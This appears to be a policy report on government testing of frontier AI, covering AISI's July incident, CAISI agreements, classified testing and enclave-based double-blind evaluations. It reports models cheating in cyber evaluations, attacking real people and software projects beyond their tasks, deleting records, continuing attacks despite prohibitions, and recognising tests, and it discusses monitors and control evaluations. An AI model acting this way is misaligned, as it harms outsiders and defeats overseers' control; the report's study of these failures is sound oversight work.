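AISI had some warning, having reported on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, that every model it tested had sometimes cheated in its cyber evaluations. It defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for older models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

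### Why AISI says this was not a sandbox escape

The agents reached the internet over a connection that AISI had given them, and AISI found no attempt to break out of the virtual machines or attack its own systems. By contrast, the Hugging Face breach earlier that month was a sandbox escape, because OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test before they entered another company's servers.

The description "not an escape" is accurate, and the distinction matters to engineers because the failure lay in the network connection. A stronger virtual machine would not have prevented any of the 19 actions. But the description offers limited assurance to people outside the test, because the agents could still reach them.

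The incident was also, in effect, an unplanned test of AISI's own control measures. The isolation worked, but the permissions were too broad and the monitoring detected the problem late. A stranger who had not agreed to take part did the human review that stopped the malicious code.

### From alert to containment

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code submission. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and suspended its staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

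Over the following hours and days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. It told GitHub, the code-sharing platform the agents had used, about the incident before publishing anything. The two organisations removed what the agents had left there and notified the users involved. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

An hour from alert to response is quick, but the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, so agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days before anyone at AISI noticed. A monitor that read the transcripts as they were being written might have cut that delay to minutes.

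### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute has made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence body.

Internet access now needs a specific justification, whereas cyber tests used to have it by default. AISI also committed to building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, which all its other evaluations already had. Such controls let an agent reach some outside services but not others. They are hard to set for a site like GitHub, where an agent may have a legitimate need to download a tool but can also send code and messages to strangers. Testers have to allow the downloads and block the sending,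 or keep local copies of whatever the agents need.

The second change is real-time monitoring, which can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. AISI therefore now applies its own control measure to the agents it tests. This complicates control evaluations, because AISI's monitor might stop the agent before the developer's monitor has produced a result. Testers could avoid this by recording the developer's monitor's result first, or by letting AISI's monitor intervene only when an agent tries to act outside the test.

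AISI also reassessed how it designs evaluations. Its testers are to assume that a capable model may go beyond its assigned task, and to limit in advance what it could do in that case. Extra checks are meant to confirm that each task is correctly specified and that the agent can solve it in the intended way.

AISI describes this as the first phase of the work, and it resumed most of its evaluations. The pause had lasted about two months and spanned the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. AISI tested that model before release, but if the pause held throughout, the testing did not include its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

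Configuration errors have continued. In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a hardened simulated company network whose security design the NCSC had helped review. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the range's router settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The mistake was inside the simulated network, and AISI disclosed it with the results. A similar mistake in the controls between a range and the internet would be much more serious.

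### Why the model acted as it did

On 23 October, AISI (2026) published an investigation into the model's behaviour, not the faults in the test. During the attack, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If this was a genuine mistake, better information should have stopped the model.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by replaying the incident. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its record of work with a shorter summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the responses to its commands, or asked it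 whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it kept attacking. With 16 additions, it continued in every sample the researchers observed. When they also inserted a section that told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. (With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 3% and 31%.)

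The last result matters for test design because AISI had given the agents no explicit limits in July. A prohibition seems to help a great deal, and it might help more in the task prompt, where testers would normally put it. But a failure rate of one in eight is far too high to rely on an instruction for containment.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, of which Mythos 5 was the worst, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that the attack would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers think it may have done better partly because it suspected it was in an alignment test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

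The two organisations also had to decide who could read the evidence. A few researchers on each side worked with the complete transcripts, and a larger group saw versions without the sensitive passages. AISI had access to the raw reasoning of every model in the study, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and ran them all with cyber classifiers off. This is deeper access than most of the published agreements provide for, and similar terms could cover the transcripts of a control evaluation.

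METR's independent review has moved more slowly. In August, AISI said it intended to work with METR and was still discussing the scope. In the October report, Järviniemi and colleagues write that AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR and giving it relevant access, so the review was still to come when AISI published its own conclusions. The government has also announced changes to a pending cyber security bill to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

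### GPT-6 Astra in a closed simulation

AISI can study this kind of behaviour without any internet connection. On 28 September it published a test of GPT-6 Astra, run entirely in simulation, and reported that the model engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

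The October report describes a test of the same kind. In each of its 100 varied scenarios, the model is given a cybersecurity challenge, and the test records whether it attacks people or organisations unrelated to that challenge. The targets aren't real, so a successful attack does no damage, and testers can repeat the test as often as their budget allows. While internet access was under review, AISI could still use the test to find that one model attacked outsiders more than four times as often as another.

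The 29.2% figure depends on the scenarios AISI chose, all of which gave the model a hacking task with its cyber classifiers off, so it is not a forecast of how often Astra would do this in use. The comparison between the two models is more informative because both faced the same artificial conditions.

Even the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain, because Astra often recognised simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replay experiments because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. A model may attack more freely if it believes nobody is real, or hold back if it suspects its conduct is being tested, as Opus 5.5 perhaps did. If Astra spotted the simulation more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, that may explain part of the gap between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that a lack of observed failures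 in the company's own alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

AISI recommends that evaluators treat such attacks as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model says it is in a simulation. The July incident is a good reason to do so, because Mythos 5 also said that its targets were simulated when they were real people on the live internet. If a model says this in both settings, that claim cannot show that it would behave better outside the test.

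### Realism against containment

The July range and the Astra simulation are near opposite ends of a scale that runs from an open internet connection to full simulation. An open connection makes the test realistic because the agent can reach real sites and people, but it exposes outsiders to whatever the agent tries. A full simulation exposes nobody, but a capable model may recognise it. AISI's new network controls aim for a middle point between the two. They will still reduce realism somewhat, because an emptier environment is easier to recognise as a test.

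In the Zero Energy range, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But the range lacked another kind of realism. Its computers had automated protection, but no security team watched for intruders, and neither humans nor AI responded to alarms. The runs therefore measured what the models could do against automated protection alone. A range built this way could not test human review, however well AISI had reproduced the rest of the company.

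Transcripts of real incidents partly solve the problem. They record what an agent did when its actions had real consequences, and testers can safely run a monitor on them. Anthropic did this in September, after its models had breached outside systems during tests. It found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. A newer set of monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the most serious case.

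AISI's July transcripts would suit the same purpose. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic has said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. AISI could check that claim if Anthropic gave it access to the monitors. The method has limits, because a recorded agent cannot react when a monitor blocks it, and a company may have tuned its monitors on the same incident that the testers replay.

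The conflict is a little less severe for control evaluations than it appears from the July incident, because the developer's monitors and permissions stay in place. Testers still need an outer barrier that holds when those safeguards fail.

### The Irregular tests and Anthropic's halt

AISI had opened the internet connection deliberately, whereas in a series of tests for Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers did not know a connection was open. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it anyway.

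In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its user data in bulk and deleted records. OpenAI disclosed a related case from a test with Irregular, a company that runs cyber evaluations for AI developers. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that, according to Irregular, its customers' public disclosures all stem from the same issue in one evaluation scenario.

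| Test | Internet access | Instructions on internet use | Known effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges, July 2026 | Open on purpose | No explicit limits | Attempts on real people and a software project; no harm found |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Open by mistake | Prompt said there was none | Access to real systems; data taken and records deleted in one case |
| OpenAI's test with Irregular | Open by mistake | Prompt said there was none | Model exploited a real website |

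These breaches took longer to find than AISI's. Anthropic discovered three of them by searching about 141,000 old transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January and was found in August while staff were assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar or greater severity. SC Media reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

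AISI took up to three days to discover its problem, and Anthropic took about seven months in the slowest case. AISI was probably faster partly because it ran the agents, watched the network and kept the transcripts itself. When a contractor builds the environment and the developer reviews the results, each may assume that the other has checked the connection. SC Media's column says contracts should ensure that a tester who later discovers a faulty setup can tell each customer which of the customer's runs used it. A government that tests on a developer's premises or hires a contractor would need the right to the same information.

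Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days before the AISI incident began, so the incident cannot have caused the halt. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, the halt applied to unreleased models, which may explain why AISI was still running Mythos 5, which approved organisations could already use. Anthropic has since resumed the evaluations, but outside partners must now meet certain requirements before they run pre-release models without cyber safeguards.

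### Whether developers will still hand over models

Developers have tightened their terms since July but still share models with outside testers. Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* reports that OpenAI said it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access and what conditions should stop a test. OpenAI also kept working with the contractor, Irregular, which published its results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. According to OpenAI, as reported in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, AISI later received a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

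AISI did not get to test some new models in September, reportedly because of American policy. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first submitting it to AISI, which it had never done before. Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior US official described this as standing policy for every new frontier model from an American company. The July incident may have made the request easier to justify, but the official did not cite it.

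The gap did not last. The Indian Express reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but warned against assuming that access to another country's technology is permanent. The alignment investigation of 23 October includes both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, one of the models covered by the reported White House request. AISI therefore had both within weeks of their release, with classifiers off and the raw reasoning visible. Access after release is useful for research but comes too late to inform a decision about release.

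AISI still relies on companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). A company deciding whether to cooperate now has to consider that its model may end up in the news because someone else left a connection open. But the company can also learn more about its model. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as its summer incidents revealed, and AISI's transcripts gave it another case to study.

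A developer would be right to demand proof of the new network controls before lending AISI its monitors and a copy of its working environment for a control evaluation. It would have less reason to consider a government platform the riskier choice, because tests that developers themselves had commissioned breached real systems months earlier without anyone noticing.

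## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and classified testing

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Its latest agreements provide for testing in classified environments, where it can use secret information about threats and work with specialists from the security agencies. The centre became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after it had done nearly all of its known testing.

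### From two companies to five

The first agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

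On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reports. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the main terms and practices:

- CAISI evaluates models before release and can continue testing them afterwards.
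- Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Evaluators from across government may take part.
- The agreements support testing in classified environments.

A March presentation by NIST (2026) describes two more terms of the memoranda then in force. CAISI shares its results with developers in confidence so that they can improve their safeguards. The companies also waive their terms of service so that CAISI can try to break through a model's protections. Ordinary customers agree not to do this, and a company can close the account of anyone who tries.

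These are good terms for a capability test, and they cover much of what AISI asked developers for in 2024. But the safeguards in question are mainly those that stop customers from misusing a model. None of the published terms gives CAISI access to the monitors, permissions or human reviewers that a company uses to control its own agents. The agreements may go further than NIST's summaries. NIST says the agreements are flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, so CAISI might be able to ask for such access without renegotiating.

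### More than 40 evaluations

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased leading models, but it has published reports on only a handful. Two were the joint tests with AISI of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. Since then, most of its published evaluations have covered Chinese models, so the public learns less about the companies that give CAISI the most access. The reports on Chinese models include NIST's on DeepSeek in September 2025 and CAISI's on Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and they mostly measure how far China trails the United States. For example, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

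Some of the unpublished work has led to fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said that CAISI and AISI had tested successive versions of its misuse classifiers, and that one finding led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching them.

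The companies' accounts show that CAISI can find serious weaknesses and that developers act on its reports. They don't show how many problems remain unfixed, because the companies chose which findings to disclose. In these tests, however, as in AISI's tests of biological misuse safeguards, the adversary was an outsider rather than one of the company's own AI agents.

### What a classified environment adds and costs

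A classified environment consists of rooms, computers and networks approved for secret information. Only people with the right security clearance may use it, and its networks are normally cut off from the internet.

Some tests can only be run in a classified environment. To test whether a model can state a secret fact about nuclear weapons, for example, a tester has to include that fact in the question or the marking scheme. Much of this knowledge is held outside the Commerce Department, so CAISI chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members in November 2024 included the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber-defence agency CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. More than ten agencies were taking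 part by May 2026. Members contribute experts and technical infrastructure, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

The taskforce also shares findings with other parts of the national security community for use in their own work. This makes the tests more useful to the government, but if a developer signs an agreement with CAISI, several other agencies may also read the results.

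An isolated network also helps contain agents during testing. The agents in AISI's July incident reached strangers over an open internet connection, which an isolated network would have prevented. The test network would also need to be separate from other classified systems, because an agent that got into those could do more damage than one on the public internet.

The main drawback of classified testing is that it restricts who can take part. A clearance can take months to obtain and is generally closed to foreign citizens, who make up a large share of AI researchers. Few people have both a clearance and experience testing advanced models. The company's own engineers may also lack clearance and so be unable to read the transcripts that show how their monitor failed. CAISI could give them an unclassified summary, but engineers usually need the details to fix a fault.

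Reproducing a developer's live systems on the isolated network would also be hard. A monitor may depend on other models, internal databases and employees who respond to its alarms. The developer would have to recreate all of this, get it approved and keep it up to date. If it fell out of date, testers would be judging safeguards that the developer had already replaced.

Most control evaluations would gain little from a classified environment, because the secrets they involve belong mainly to the company. The exceptions are evaluations where the staged harm relies on government secrets, such as an intrusion technique known to the NSA but not to the public. Testers could run those evaluations in a classified environment and the rest outside it.

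### Whether the models move

NIST has not said whether companies send their models into classified environments or whether testers reach them remotely. Its wording, that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", is compatible with three arrangements:

- Testers question the model over an ordinary API, then compare its answers with secret information in a secure room. The model does not move.
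- The developer or a cloud company runs a copy of the model on servers approved for classified work, and testers reach it over a classified network.
- The government copies the weights onto its own isolated machines.

The first arrangement fails if the test questions are classified, because testers cannot send classified text to an ordinary commercial server. For these tests, they need a copy of the model on approved hardware.

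At least two AI companies have agreed to let their models run in secure government settings outside CAISI. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret environment. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists to use in their research. Neither case shows what the companies have agreed with CAISI.

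CAISI's unclassified work is better documented. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud-based APIs. A company deciding whether to share its weights with the government would want to know how well the government could protect them. In March 2026, NIST was still planning its standard for high-security AI data centres, starting with a workshop and a review of the gaps in existing standards.

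### When the government can run the model itself

In the same assessment, CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by Z.ai, a company in Beijing. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers, so it did not have to send any test questions to Z.ai. It chose the compressed version that Z.ai appears to offer users, and checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's reported scores on two benchmarks.

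| | Closed American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model ran | Servers reached over an API | CAISI's own cloud servers |
| Safeguards outside the model | Off for capability tests, on for safeguard tests | None |
| Changes to the model | Need the developer's cooperation | Up to CAISI |
| Limits on the number of runs | Developer's usage limits and release date | CAISI's computing budget |

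CAISI did not remove the refusals that GLM-5.2 had learned in training, although anyone with the model's weights can do so. A red team preparing a hostile agent would want that option.

Testing can be more limited when a model's weights are not yet public, as with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot made the model available on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, attributes its small selection of tests to the model's "hosting setup". It does not explain that setup or establish that either government ran the weights.

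Because of these limits, CAISI and AISI had to estimate Kimi K3's overall cyber skill from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. They also gave the model ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack once. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%.

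A government with the weights could narrow that range by running the test hundreds of times. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt on the same network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices. Running 300 attempts would cost about $14,000 with GLM-5.2, or about $25,500 with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85 each. Either sum is small for a government, so usage limits and deadlines are more likely than price to restrict testing.

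TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights. AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were released. As of late November, AISI's blog had listed no follow-up.

The weights are still not enough for a control evaluation, because they do not include the developer's control measures. A government could do useful research by building and testing its own controls around GLM-5.2, but it would learn nothing about how Z.ai supervises the agents it runs internally.

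### No published control evaluation

NIST's presentation in March 2026 listed CAISI's four types of evaluation: general capabilities, national security, rapid assessments of Chinese models, and agent security. Control evaluation was not on the list, and CAISI's published model assessments do not include any control evaluations.

CAISI's agent-security tests come closest to a control evaluation. CAISI built a simulated office with email, calendars and documents, hid malicious instructions in the files, and measured how often an agent reading those files abandoned its assigned task and carried out the attacker's. The agent in these tests is the victim of an attack, not the adversary as in a control evaluation, but a hijacked agent behaves much like a hostile one, so CAISI could reuse the environment. It would need to add a company's monitor and record whether the monitor caught the agent after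 the hijacking.

In October 2026, CAISI also published advice on control with the NSA and CISA, in the form of ten practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes recommendations to give agents only the permissions they need, route their network traffic through a monitored gateway and be able to stop them quickly. The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. A staged attack in a control evaluation would not count, because the red team ordered it, but it could if the agent went beyond those orders.

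CAISI has not published a control evaluation, but it may have run one. It keeps most of its results confidential, and some of its work may be classified. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking in August why its safety reports had ceased. There could easily be no public record of a control evaluation run in the second half of 2026.

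There are also reasons to doubt that it happened. AP reports that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and no permanent leader. A control evaluation takes more staff time and deeper access than the tests CAISI is known to run. Secrecy does not fully explain the lack of an announcement, because AISI was able to announce its own tests of companies' internal monitors. CAISI probably had no established programme of control evaluations in March 2026, since NIST would have had little reason to leave one off a general list. Its work since then is much less certain.

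### What the law keeps confidential

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner does not have to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

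A company's description of its monitor would fit this exemption well, especially if its agreement with CAISI included a promise of confidentiality. Unlike the British exemption, the American one does not require weighing the company's commercial interests against the public interest. A requester who is refused can sue, and a judge can examine the documents in private.

Officials also face personal penalties under the Trade Secrets Act. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year, and must lose their job. The Act applies mainly to federal officers and employees, but most staff at the Energy Department's national laboratories work for contractors. A developer that expects TRAINS members from those laboratories to see its safeguards would therefore want separate contractual promises from them.

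CAISI's own findings have weaker protection from disclosure. Like section 41 in Britain, Exemption 4 may not cover a flaw that the testers discover themselves. Another exemption covers some internal deliberations, but not every test result. Protection is stronger under a cooperative research and development agreement, where Congress allows an agency to protect commercially sensitive results for up to five years. CAISI uses such agreements with private evaluators, but NIST's March presentation lists CAISI's agreements with AI developers as memoranda. A company about to show CAISI its monitors would have good reason to ask for a cooperative research and development agreement instead.

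Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Details of a flaw that would help a foreign state steal model weights might qualify. The order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment or hide a mistake, so a poor test result alone would not justify classification. Properly classified information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and leaking it can bring much heavier penalties than leaking a trade secret.

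American law therefore substantially protects a company that hands over its own material, but it does little to ensure that the public learns whether a safeguard works. These rules would not stop CAISI and a company from agreeing in advance to publish a short result, such as the number of staged attacks and the share that the monitor caught, while keeping the monitor's design confidential.

### Who in Washington gets access

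In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for government testing. According to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may ask the government to assess whether a model meets a classified threshold for cyber capability. If it does, the government asks the participating developer for up to 30 days of access to the model before the developer releases it to "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure.

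Thirty days would be ample time for the roughly 3,000 trials needed to bring the upper bound on a miss rate down to 0.1%. But the order concerns a model's cyber capabilities, and its published outline does not give testers the company's monitors. Testers could not run a control evaluation unless the company voluntarily provided those monitors.

The order also gives the leading role to the security agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and technical staff and do not depend on money from AI developers. They could also ease the shortage of people qualified to do classified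 tests.

Outsiders cannot yet judge how the system works. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework but did not release it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unreleased on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September comes closer to control measures. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as taking part in the December meeting where companies agreed dates for carrying out the accord. By the end of 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls, including controls to ensure that models do not access systems in unexpected ways.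 Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

A control evaluation could test these safeguards, but the published milestones assign the outside check to an auditor hired by the company. They do not give CAISI or any other agency a right to examine the controls. AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. The accord and CAISI's testing agreements also do not cover the same companies. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but do not appear in NIST's announcements of testing agreements, while Microsoft has a testing agreement but was not among the companies at the December meeting.

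Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Two former officials told AP that the White House recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

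The change could improve access to safeguards, because companies may find it harder to refuse a request backed by the White House, such as its reported request in September about withholding new models from AISI. But a request from an intelligence chief is more likely to lead to classified testing, which would make it harder for anyone outside government to learn whether the safeguards had passed.

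## Hardware enclaves in which neither side sees the other's secrets

A government cannot send classified test questions to a developer's ordinary servers, and a developer has good reason not to copy its weights onto government machines. A hardware enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides code and data even from the machine's owner, could solve both problems. A test could then run the model on the questions without revealing the weights to the government or the questions to the developer. Pilots in 2024 and 2026 showed that this works for lists of questions, but none of them was a control evaluation, which would be much harder to fit inside an enclave.

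### The two-sided secrecy problem

Debates about outside testing focus mostly on the developer's secrets, but Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing methods are particularly poor at protecting the evaluator's. When an evaluator tests a model over an API, the developer receives every question in readable form. A contract may forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the evaluator cannot easily check whether the developer complies, and questions can end up in training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models.

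In a control evaluation, the secret material is a set of staged attacks. A company that had seen them could adjust its monitor to catch those attacks without making it better at catching others. This could happen even if no one meant to cheat, since engineers naturally fix the failures they know about.

The evaluator can instead run the model itself, as CAISI did with the open-weight GLM-5.2. But Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

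### How a test runs inside an enclave

The details vary between systems, but a typical test follows these steps:

1. The two sides agree on the software that will run and on what output may leave. Each can give the other a mock version of its secret material, so that both can write code that works together.
2. One side provides a machine, often rented from a cloud company, and loads the software. As each layer loads, the machine computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
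3. The processor signs the hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer put into the chip. The result is a remote attestation.
4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, makes sure the attestation is fresh, and compares the hashes with those of the agreed software.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends its encrypted weights and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions. Each releases its decryption key to that enclave alone.
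6. The test runs in memory that the processor encrypts, so the cloud company cannot read it.
7. The agreed output goes to whoever is entitled to it, and the enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key.

The side that provided the machine can switch it off at any time but has no other special power.

A matching hash proves little unless each side knows what the software does. Ideally, the code is public, so anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash. But developers also regard some of the code that runs their models as secret. Trask and colleagues propose that the developer hide those parts and let a checking tool confirm that the hidden code uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. An evaluator can hide parts of its own test code in the same way.

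### The 2024 pilot with AISI and Anthropic

OpenMined, which had earlier partnered with AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, tested such an enclave in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the set-up. AISI and Anthropic each kept their material on a small group of servers that they ran themselves. The enclave was on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI, with an AMD processor that encrypts its memory. OpenMined's PySyft software handled the approvals and transfers.

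GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, stood in for AISI's confidential tests. The software ran the test and delivered the result to the researcher who had requested it. The participants did not publish a score, which would have meant little with only five rows.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent nearly all the rest writing and approving the test together, so they identified coordination between people as the main thing to improve.

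The pilot differed greatly from a test of a frontier model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion is more than 600 times as large. The researcher could also see GPT-2's full design, whereas Anthropic would want to hide the design of its own models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that both sides used public material, so the pilot missed its central milestone of protecting real secrets.

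### Gemini and two secret sets of prompts

OpenMined reached that milestone in 2026 with Google DeepMind. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the results on 27 August. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive commercial model, so "frontier-class" is a generous description. But both its weights and the test prompts were secret.

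In one of the two tests, AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark produced by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. In the other, the government-backed Singapore AI Safety Institute tested whether the company's secret model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context. The institute used its own private prompts and did not show them to the company.

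AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them by hand. Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers. The published accounts demonstrate the method but do not include scores, so readers cannot use them to judge the model's safety.

The AVERI test also fell short of the full design. Google judged it too large a job to replace all its proprietary code with open-source parts, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything that ran. Outsiders could not rebuild every part of the enclave's operating software and confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

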